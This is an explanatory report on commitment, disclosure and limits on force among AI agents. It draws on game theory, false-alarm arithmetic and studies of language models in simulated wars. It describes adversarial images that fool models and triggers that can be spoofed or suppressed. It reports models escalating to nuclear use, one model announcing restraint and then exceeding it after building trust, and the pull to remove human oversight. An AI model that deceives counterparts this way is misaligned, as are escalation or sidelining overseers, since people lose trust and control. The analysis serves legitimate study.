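For example, suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Country 2 wins 70 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is strong. If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whether it is strong or weak, and country 1 keeps 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2, only a weak country 2 accepts, but country 1 averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it makes the lower offer. If country 2 is strong, they fight, and on average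 country 1 gets 0.2 and country 2 gets 0.6. A peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7 would have given each of them 0.1 more.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that reads the other's program before deciding what to do and what to reveal. Country 2's program could reveal its strength only to a program that offers a strong opponent 0.7 and leaves the weak point alone. They prove a folk theorem for these games, like Tennenholtz's for games without secrets. Programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever it privately knows, at least what it could get if the others punished it as hard as they could without telling it their secrets. These include every efficient outcome, so in principle hidden information never has to cause the two countries to fight.

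The theorem assumes that nobody can fake what they disclose, that the players choose their programs independently and start from the same beliefs, and that they share a source of random numbers. It also assumes that each program binds its owner. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have this degree of transparency and commitment. Like the other folk theorem, this one does not determine which outcome the players will reach.

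They also extended the ε-grounded FairBot to build a version that does not depend on matching code. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates without checking. A cheating program can therefore gain at most ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent if ε is 1 percent. The programs must also be unable to tell whether they are running for real or inside another program's simulation. Otherwise, a program could behave well only in the simulation.

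Inspecting an agent's code may also expose secrets that the agent is supposed to reveal only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer that reports only their decisions, much like Schlegel and Sun's inspector that forgets.

### When the power to disclose does harm

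Disclosure without commitment can leave a defender worse off than having nothing to disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker does not know which. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| What the attacker does | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
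|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stays at home | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker learns nothing, its average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

The defender now has a loyal AI that knows the defender's strength and can publish proof of it. When the defender is strong, the AI publishes, the attacker does not attack, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker knows that the AI would have published proof of strength, so it infers from silence that the defender is weak. A weak defender then suffers a major attack and gets −10 whether the AI publishes or not. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI never makes a mistake. If the AI could commit beforehand to publishing nothing, the average would return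 to 2.

Both sides would also do better than with no disclosure if the attacker could bind itself to make only a minor attack on a defender that admits to being weak, and none on a strong one. The attacker would then average 2 and the defender 2.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem allows this kind of arrangement. But if the AI cannot hide its weakness by staying silent, the attacker has no reason to bind itself, because it averages 2.5 by attacking the defenders whose silence exposes them. An agent can therefore trade information about its strength for a limit on the attack only if it is able to withhold that information.

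Mattsson and colleagues show that even private advice can hurt the player who receives it. In another of their games, the defender gets 3 if nobody knows a certain fact. If an AI tells only the defender, the defender gets 2, because the attacker knows that the defender has an informed adviser and changes its plans.

### Paying to look harmless

A state's intentions can be hidden, just as its weapons can. Patell and Guest model this with a state A that will later be strong enough to overwhelm B. Only an aggressive A would gain from doing so, and B cannot tell whether A is aggressive or restrained. B can start a preventive war now, in which each side loses c. If B waits and A later overwhelms it, B loses V_B, which is more than c, and an aggressive A gains V_D. A can accept a loss of m to reassure B.

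Take c = 3, V_D = 10 and V_B = 60. Suppose A pays a sunk cost m now, which it never gets back. A restrained A would pay up to 3, the cost of the war it wants to avoid. An aggressive A would pay up to 13, because waiting in peace also gets it the 10 it hopes to win later. Any price too high for an aggressive A is also too high for a restrained A, so B learns nothing from seeing A pay. The same is true if A pays in later installments that do not depend on what it does.

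Tying one's hands means arranging to lose m only if one breaks the promise, as with a deposit in escrow. This works if m is at least V_D, here 10, because then even an aggressive A keeps its promise.

Tied hands can also reveal A's type, but only in the unusual case where an aggressive A prefers war now to leaving its advantage unused, for instance because it fears that B will catch up. The penalty must also be at least V_D + c, or 13. A restrained A would then accept the penalty, and an aggressive one would refuse it.

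Patell and Guest describe two complications. The power-shift problem is that m has to outweigh V_D even after A has become dominant. This problem also weakens escrow. The type-shift problem is that A's government or its aims may change in the meantime, and power itself may change them. In their model, if a restrained A may turn aggressive and overwhelm B, B holds back only if the chance of this is at most c/V_B, which is 5 percent with the numbers above. A 2 percent chance each year would exceed that within three years. A penalty that deters even an aggressive government also covers this risk, unless the later government wants dominance more than anyone allowed for.

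The same threshold can also work in A's favor if B doubts that A will ever gain a decisive advantage. If B thinks there is a one in four chance that A will gain one, it can tolerate a one in five chance that A would abuse it, since the combined chance is 5 percent. Patell and Guest therefore think that restraint is more achievable than in their hardest case, and that several modest measures together might be enough.

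A locked program has an advantage over a cabinet because it has no elections and does not grow more ambitious. But its type still changes whenever its owner replaces it with a new version.

### When nobody can see how strong the lock is

An opponent may know that A has locked its limit without knowing how hard the lock would be to break. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies this problem in contracts, where one side can later go back on the contract it offers and the other side does not know how tempted the first will be to do so. Li proves that everyone then does only as well as if they were known to have the least commitment power possible.

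In Li's main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate. If the borrower defaults, a court seizes its assets, which only the borrower can value accurately. If the investor could see what borrowers owned, one with assets of 0.8, in the model's units, would offer 50 percent interest and get a payoff of 0.25, while one with 0.24 could credibly offer only 20 percent and would get 0.16. When the investor cannot see what they own, both offer 20 percent and get 0.16.

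The richer borrower cannot stand out by offering 50 percent, because the poorer one would copy the offer, take the larger loan and default. The two also cannot both settle on a higher rate that only the richer one will pay. An investor who expected some defaults would lend cautiously, and the richer borrower could then get a larger loan by offering slightly less interest, which appeals only to a borrower who means to repay. This last step relies on the investor inferring from the unexpected offer that the borrower will repay, a standard assumption called the intuitive criterion.

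Li proves a version of the result for cases in which breaking the contract destroys value, as a breach in war would. Applied to limits, the result suggests that B will assume A's lock is the weakest one B cannot rule out. Proof that none of A's locks falls below a certain standard would therefore help a great deal, but proof that they are good on average would not help at all. Li finds the same with credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its band. The model covers a single deal, and Li notes that studies of repeated relationships have reached the opposite conclusion, so a long record of kept limits might still reassure B to some extent.

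### Punishment without end

Two sides might also maintain a limit by punishing lapses and then making peace again. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, proves when this cycle can continue indefinitely. An aggressive country wants a payment from its neighbor in every period. It can ask for the payment or go to war for it. In some periods the neighbor cannot pay, but only the neighbor knows this. Yared's example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the young United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans often missed payments, partly because their government was poor and Congress resisted. Tripoli raised its demands, and war followed in 1801.

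Yared studies the equilibria that waste the least. After a missed payment, the aggressive country first asks for more next time, because a larger payment penalizes the neighbor without destroying anything. If misfortunes continue, the arrears grow until only the threat of war can make the neighbor pay them. By then, both countries know that the neighbor has been paying whenever it could, so the war punishes an honest country. The war is still necessary, because if wars never happened, the neighbor would always claim it couldn't pay. Every period of peace therefore carries some risk of a later war.

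The war can be temporary, since the aggressive country may forgive the neighbor after a round of fighting. Whether it can keep forgiving depends on L, the neighbor's loss in each period of war. Let x̄ be the largest payment the neighbor could ever make and β the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If L ≤ x̄/β, the two countries end up in what Yared calls total war, meaning war in every period with no more negotiation. If L is larger, temporary wars can recur forever, although some equilibria still end in total war. For example, if x̄ is 9 and β is 0.9, the threshold is 10, so war eventually becomes permanent if the neighbor loses 8 per period but need not if it loses 12.

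When larger payments are possible, the countries can cross that threshold. Both are better off at the start, because the aggressive country can ask for more instead of fighting, but the longer peace ends in total war.

In Yared's model, better information can lead to either peace or total war. If the aggressive country could see when its neighbor was unable to pay, patient countries could live in permanent peace, with total war only as a threat. If it received only a detailed but imperfect clue each time a payment failed, forgiveness would disappear from the efficient equilibria, and any war would be total. An agent that can partly read its opponent's code gets this kind of imperfect clue. The model leaves out disarmament, misfortunes that last more than one period, and any effort by the aggressive country to find out more, so it is a weak guide to how long a real war would last.

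### Limits that nobody can revise

A program that neither side can change would solve Powell's problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 next year, with Δ still 0.25. Without such a program, B attacks now, because it expects 0.45 from an unlimited war today and at most 0.35 once A is stronger. The attack leaves A with an expected 0.05. A program that permanently fixed A's share anywhere between 0.05 and 0.55 would leave both sides better off than the war would.

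They would still have to decide where in that range to settle, and the decision would be final. Fearon studied this problem for treaties in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, states first bargain over terms and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep to them. The more they care about the future, the easier the deal is to enforce. But they also have to live with its terms for longer, so each has more reason to bargain hard and delay. Code that nobody can revise is the extreme case. During the delay, A grows stronger, B grows more impatient to attack, and each still has the same reasons to hide what it has.

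A limit that automatically followed the balance of power would avoid a final decision, but it would bring back B's reason to attack now, because B could foresee its share shrinking. B will accept a limit only if A's share never rises above 0.55. Next year, A could get 0.65 by breaking the limit, so the lock has to hold even when A would gain at least 0.10 from breaking it. A limit more favorable to B needs a stronger lock. If B holds out for one that gives A only 0.3, A's gain from breaking it will be 0.35.

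## Deception, false alarms and races to commit

A limit that an agent cannot break can still fail if someone else can control when it lifts. Many limits have a trigger, an observed condition that releases the agent from the limit or sets off a penalty. The agent learns whether the condition holds only from its sensors and messages, so an enemy, or an outsider who wants both sides to fight, can tamper with that evidence instead of the limit itself.

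### Faking an attack and hiding one

An active shield stays locked until its owner comes under attack, so B can keep A's shield locked by hiding an attack. Automatic degradation locks A's assets if A strikes first, so B can trigger it by faking a first strike by A. A, in turn, can gain by faking an attack on itself to unlock its shield, or by hiding its own first strike to keep its assets unlocked.

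| Device | How B could cheat | How A could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that unlocks A's weapons if B attacks | Hide a real attack, so the weapons stay locked | Fake an attack by B, so the weapons open for a first strike |
| Penalty that locks A's assets if A attacks | Fake a strike by A, so A loses its assets | Hide A's own strike, so A keeps them |

Patell and Guest suggest that hiding an attack may be easier than faking one when the device relies on messages, because blocking a message is often easier than forging one that passes cryptographic checks. Faking an attack may be easier when the device relies on physical signs such as radar echoes or ground tremors, because a real attack is hard to conceal completely.

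This explains why negotiations over a trigger could stall. A would propose physical sensors for the shield. It could fool them by faking an attack, but it could also argue truthfully that they make it hard for B to hide an attack. B would propose signed messages, which it could block, and could argue equally well that they are hard for A to forge. The two would swap positions for the penalty. Each side should therefore be suspicious of any trigger the other accepts readily.

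Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't settle the dispute. If the shield opens only when both agree, A has to fake both, but B can keep it locked by suppressing one. If either is enough, A has to fake only one and B has to suppress both.

### Sensors that can be fooled

A trigger that has to recognize an attack would probably use a neural network to interpret its sensors. Current models have little adversarial robustness, which is the ability to cope with inputs designed to mislead them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered images so that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 responded to something quite different from what a person would see. Across hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or miss banned content, the success rate ranged from 22 to 100 percent, depending on the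 model and the task. The team used basic methods known for about a decade and had no access to the models' inner workings. They consider the problem largely unsolved.

An army trying to fool a drone can rarely edit the drone's images directly. It usually has to change the scene in front of the camera, which makes subtle changes harder. But Zhang and colleagues note that cruder changes to physical objects often work just as well.

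Inspection could make this worse. If B has A's network to verify a limit, B can also search for inputs that the network misreads. This is another reason to put the limit in a short program that B may read and to keep the network secret.

Patell and Guest warn that poor robustness may persist even as AI becomes much more capable, and that researchers have published little about it in systems meant to detect military aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists it as one reason governments will not let machines decide on nuclear launches.

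### The arithmetic of false alarms

Triggers also fail without deception. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more missiles and knew the system was new, so he did not report an attack. The system had misread sunlight passing through cloud as missiles, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts.

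Suppose an agent repeatedly checks whether its opponent has broken the limit, and each check has a 0.001 chance of raising a false alarm. If one alarm ends the limit permanently, the limit survives 1,000 checks with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent that checks every minute makes 1,000 checks in under 17 hours.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree cuts the false-alarm rate to one in a million per check, and the limit then survives 1,000 checks with probability 0.999. But if each sensor misses 5 percent of real breaches, the agent misses nearly 10 percent, because both sensors detect a breach only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time.

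| What raises an alarm | Chance the limit survives 1,000 checks | Real breaches missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.37 | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.14 | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.999 | 9.75% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.997 | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than relying on a single sensor. An enemy also has to fool two sensors to fake an attack or to hide one.

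These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects every sensor at once, requiring two sensors to agree cuts the rate only to about 0.0001, and the limit survives 1,000 checks 90 percent of the time. An enemy would look for such a cause, so the rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to how often false alarms will occur once someone is trying to cause them.

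When breaches are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If one check in 10,000 coincides with a real breach, only about 9 percent of a single sensor's alarms are real. Requiring two independent sensors to agree raises that share to 99 percent.

The United States has weighed similar trade-offs. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines the 2011 rules of the command responsible for American nuclear forces. According to the rules, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. Warning of a missile attack on North America relies on both infrared and radar evidence. Commanders nearer the fighting, who may have only minutes to react, get faster warnings and accept that more of them will be false. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release one of these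 faster warnings, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis, when a mistake would probably be most dangerous. Hayes also points out that the two warning systems share satellites and ground stations, so a single fault could affect both.

### Provocation and tampering

An outsider may gain from a false alarm that hurts both sides. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two others. If an outsider, C, wants A and B to exhaust each other, it only has to forge evidence of a breach by B that A's program accepts. If A has published its program to reassure B, C can read it too. One forgery could release both sides from their limits, because B's program would treat A's response as a breach. If C tried once a month with a 5 percent chance of success each time, the limits would have a 29 percent chance of lasting two years.

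A could reduce this risk by showing its program only to B. The two sides could also agree to exchange sensor records before either responds to an alarm, but each would then have to wait while the other prepared its answer.

Someone could also tamper with the link between the sensors and the lock, so the designers have to decide what a weapon should do when it receives no signal. An enemy who cuts the link can release a weapon that unlocks without a signal, or disable one that stays locked.

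The Soviet Union faced this choice with Dead Hand, a semiautomatic system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Loss of contact therefore counted as evidence only after an explosion, and the system did not launch by itself.

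### What an alarm should set off

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. Suppose A and B play the first version of the limit game at every check, and both break the limit whenever an alarm has released A from it. If the false-alarm rate is 0.001 and the release is permanent, each side's payoff averages about 2.26 over 1,000 checks, compared with 3 if no alarm sounds. If the release lasts only ten checks, the average is about 2.98.

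Temporary release can still deter cheating. B gains 2 by breaching alone and loses 2 at each check during which both sides break the limit. If A detects a breach with probability d, the release has to last more than 1/d checks, assuming B cares about the future as much as the present. Two checks are enough if A detects 95 percent of breaches, and six are enough if it detects 20 percent.

Permanent release deters breaches more strongly, and programmers can write it in a line of code. It may still be the better choice where breaches are very tempting and false alarms are very rare.

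A response can also be proportionate. An agent that has been using force at level 3 of 10 and detects an apparent level 5 strike could respond at level 5 rather than level 8. But its opponent may have done nothing and see the response as an unprovoked breach. If each agent copies the other's last move, a single false alarm will lead them to take turns breaking the limit, with an average payoff of 2.5 each. To prevent this, they would need to agree in advance on what a response looks like and when it ends, so that neither treats it as a new offense.

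If A's program ignores one alarm a year because it might be false, B can break the limit once a year without punishment.

### Devices that also make threats credible

A promise of restraint and a threat both commit an agent to something it may later prefer not to do, so technology that makes one credible often makes the other credible too.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an example in which one player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other player can then set off a nuclear war that destroys both. Without commitments, a threat to do so isn't credible, and the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can install a program beforehand that starts the war unless it receives the coin, the first player does best to hand it over.

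The order of commitments matters too. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read a new prime minister's letter and has already ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Calling for retaliation would then bring on an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable. If the prime minister could commit first, Britain could impose its own terms by threatening to attack any enemy that planned to retaliate.

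Rice's theorem does not protect the victim of such a threat, because the party making the threat can demand one exact program and check whether the victim has installed it, without working out what any other program would do.

Third parties that hold deposits can also become tools for coercion. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow designs for sales with the same purpose. In one, a seller who can commit in advance can force a buyer to deny receiving goods that did arrive, so that the buyer loses its deposit, while in the other the ability to commit makes no difference. Checking whether a design has this weakness is computationally hard in general, though easy for two-player games in which each player can see every earlier move. An escrow for a limit on force would need this check before anyone put assets into it.

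*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data, so even a purely reassuring commitment can help a criminal. It also warns that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if their owners can make credible threats with complicated conditions. Patell and Guest point out that if a state can bind itself, its rivals have a reason to pressure it into binding itself to unreasonable demands.

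Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public reacted to automated threats. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. All three studies also found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than threats that people would carry out, though the results were inconsistent. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. The crisis was hypothetical, but the reactions suggest that a state might automate its weapons to be feared.

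Some devices favor restraint. A gate that can only block a strike cannot force its owner to launch one, so it adds little to a threat. The same design becomes dangerous if it blocks orders to recall or cancel an attack.

### Racing to commit first

The two drivers in Geffner and colleagues' example are playing chicken. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver sees it in time. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI agents could face a general version of this game. An agent that cares only about consequences will adapt to commitments it knows about, so each agent has a reason to commit first, before thinking carefully.

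In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely but define it differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing 100 square kilometers, of which B can use at most 50. The first rule gives each side 50. The second gives A about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of what each could hope for. If A has locked in the second rule and B the first, they demand 117 square kilometers in total and go to war, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

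DiGiovanni describes how delay can produce the same result. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

Suppose two agents are competing for a resource worth 100, and war is worth 20 to each. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they go to war. Let q be the chance that the other side locks in its demand. Locking in is worth 20q + 60(1 − q) and waiting is worth 40q + 50(1 − q), so locking in is better if q is below one third. Two agents that each put the chance at a quarter will therefore both lock in and go to war. If a limit on the fighting makes war worth 30 instead of 20, the threshold rises to one half, so making war less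 harmful makes locking in more tempting.

Faster verification makes it less likely that both sides commit before either has verified the other's commitment. If each side commits at a random time within 30 days and verification takes three days, this happens 19 percent of the time. If verification takes one day, it happens 7 percent of the time. A race would undo some of this improvement, because both sides would try to commit on the first day.

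### Refusing to look

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) builds these problems into a two-phase model. In the first phase, agents can commit to constraints on how they will bargain, open or close channels of information about each other's commitments, and prepare in other ways. The second phase begins when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The agents then make their demands and either settle or follow their plans for failed bargaining. Unlike much of the theory of program games, the model does not assume that the agents choose simultaneously or predict each other correctly.

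An agent in this model may have a reason to remain ignorant. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she cannot yet make credible. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, expecting her to see it and give way. If she can show him that she has closed the channel through which she would see his demand, he gains nothing by committing early. Schelling had noted that among people, too, a threat cannot influence someone who never receives it. But Bob can also close his channel, and then each may commit without seeing the other's demand.

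Looking at the other side's program can also leave an agent worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* considers a trusted server that stores each side's program. Alice can write hers to demand more if Bob read it before choosing his own, reasoning that anyone who looks first probably intends to adjust to what they see. Bob may then prefer risking war to looking.

This is a serious problem for verifiable limits, because the same channel carries both threats and proof of restraint. An agent that refuses to read its opponent's code can't be coerced through it, but also can't use it to confirm that the opponent has limited its force. The two sides could perhaps use separate channels, one of which would reveal only whether a limit on force is in place.

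### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make only a partial commitment at first. An agent could promise never to accept less than 40 percent and leave its exact demand open until it knows more. Two such floors are compatible if they add up to no more than 100 percent. This gives the agent time to think, but also reveals to its opponent how far it might be pushed. DiGiovanni also suggests less direct constraints, such as putting a strong norm of impartial bargaining into an AI system's published specification. Such a norm could still lead to war if the two sides disagree about what is impartial, as with the two rules for dividing land.

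Another remedy is for both sides to register their commitments on a shared system that keeps each one tentative for a fixed period. If two demands conflict, the side that registered later can withdraw. In the example, they would then split the resource 60 to 40 instead of fighting. Each side still has a reason to register first, and the later side can refuse to withdraw. Both also have to give up commitments made outside the system. The delay also weakens promises of restraint, because a limit that takes effect in a week does not protect against an attack before then.

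A third remedy is a clause that withdraws an agent's demand if it conflicts with the other agent's. DiGiovanni explains that A may prefer to leave the clause out and stand firm, because B has a reason to demand more if it knows that A will back down. With the numbers above, an agent with the clause gets 40 against a firm opponent and 50 against another agent with the clause, while two firm agents get 20 each. These are the same payoffs as for waiting and locking in, so agents choosing whether to include the clause face the original game again.

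Renegotiation programs avoid this trap by keeping the demands and changing only what happens when they conflict. An opponent that becomes more aggressive in response loses the benefit. But a race casts doubt on the assumptions DiGiovanni and colleagues relied on, such as that agents commit independently. DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the published program that guarantees each side a minimum payoff. The program offers that minimum too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to solve the problem, but he wants to confirm this formally.

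An early commitment can also rule out a later remedy. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI system from changing its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misbehavior. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. An enemy might then try to cut the system off from its overseers, and the exception would need its own trigger.

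Keeping a person in charge of the final decision would reduce several of these risks, since a person can doubt an alarm, as Petrov did, or withdraw a rash demand. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives each side a reason to take that person out of the decision.

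## How language models treat limits in simulated wars

Whether a state can safely let an AI agent decide on its own to use force depends partly on what the agent does when nothing restrains it. No language model commands an army, so researchers have models play national leaders in simulated wars. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run the governments of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that all five escalated early on, and that most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks. Newer simulations also record what a model announces before it acts.

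### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides move at the same time. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces what it will do, which Payne calls its signal, and separately chooses its actual move. The opponent sees both afterwards. The actions come from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to destroying the enemy's cities. Payne gives each option a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models do not see. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion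 to the gap, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright.

A signal in this game is an announced limit that nothing enforces. The table shows how often each model's actions came close to its signals, and the share of its games in which it reached each of three higher levels.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
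| Reached threats against cities (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side chose an option at or above the level of tactical nuclear use (450), meaning a strike on a military target. The share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower, because the options at 850 and 950 are only threats, and Payne notes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same figure for nuclear signalling, which is milder and includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

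The simulation also included accidents, in which it sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three steps higher and told only the side that had made the choice. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In one of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the model had ordered several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

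### Signals and actions

Claude's overall match rate hides a large difference between low and high levels of force.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less forceful than its signal | More forceful than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne (*Shall we play a game?*, 2026) thinks Claude built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later. Claude's private reasoning supports this in places. In one passage, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". An opponent that relied on Claude's early record would have misjudged it on the turns that mattered most.

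Part of the pattern would appear even without cunning, though. A model that picked signals and actions at random would also exceed its signals most often on the turns with its most forceful actions, because few possible signals lie above them. The scoring is also more lenient at the bottom of the ladder. Payne's overall match rates count an action as a match if it comes within 50 points of the signal. If the table follows the same rule, a model that announced limited air strikes, at 60, and then launched an all-out conventional war, at 100, would be scored as matching its signal. The 84 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether Claude would keep a limit within a conventional war.

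The models also differed in whether they settled into a limit without any agreement. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played itself, the fighting became nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2's restraint depended little on whether its opponent held back, and the other models took advantage of this, winning all four of their matches against it in games without a deadline.

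Opponents did not usually de-escalate after threats either. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27 percent of the time. Payne gives no rate for comparable turns without a threat, so it is hard to tell whether the threats had any effect.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its win rate was 0 percent without a deadline and 75 percent with one, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 percent.

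The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. One told each side that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another warned that defeat would end the nation's independence and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

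Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested deadlines more cleanly. In each round, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends if either attacks. The agents rank the outcomes as in the first version of the limit game, so each most prefers to attack alone. Every game lasts at most ten rounds, but the agents know this in only one version. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times, 20 with each of four models.

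| Version | Nobody attacked | One agent attacked | Two or more attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length unknown | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Length unknown, three agents | 15 | 14 | 51 |
| Agents know there are ten rounds | 0 | 28 | 52 |
| Length unknown, agents can send messages | 46 | 27 | 7 |

When the agents knew how many rounds a game would last, every game ended in an attack, and 60 of the 80 ended in the first round. Some of the models explained that nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody gains by holding back in the ninth to protect the tenth, and so on back to the first. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in 20 games of unknown length, but all 20 of its games with a known length ended in an attack. If a limit expires on a fixed date, agents that reason this way may break it long before then.

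The messages were not binding, but they made attacks less common. They mostly prevented wars in which both agents attacked, while the number of lone attackers hardly changed. Trust in the other side's words cannot explain much of this, because all but one of the attacks came in the first round, and by Chupilkin's description the agents could read each other's messages only from the second. The agents seem to have attacked less because they expected to be able to talk.

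### Wars without an order to win

In September 2026, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described a wargame with a very different result from Payne's. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they held nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, but without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

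League and Dawson's setup differs from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's models had a defined way to win and chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. Their results suggest that the goal did, because they changed it before the third version, but they ran each version only a few times. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately.

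Payne's rules also give escalation an advantage. Territory goes to the more forceful side, and several of the stories include a warning that backing down will set off a series of further losses. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which Payne finds alarming. But a concession in this game mainly gives the opponent territory, so a player trying to win has little reason to make one. The rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, since GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently under the same ones.

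The 95 percent figure is therefore best read as describing models trying to win a game that rewards escalation. This is only partly reassuring, because a military would presumably give its agent an objective too.

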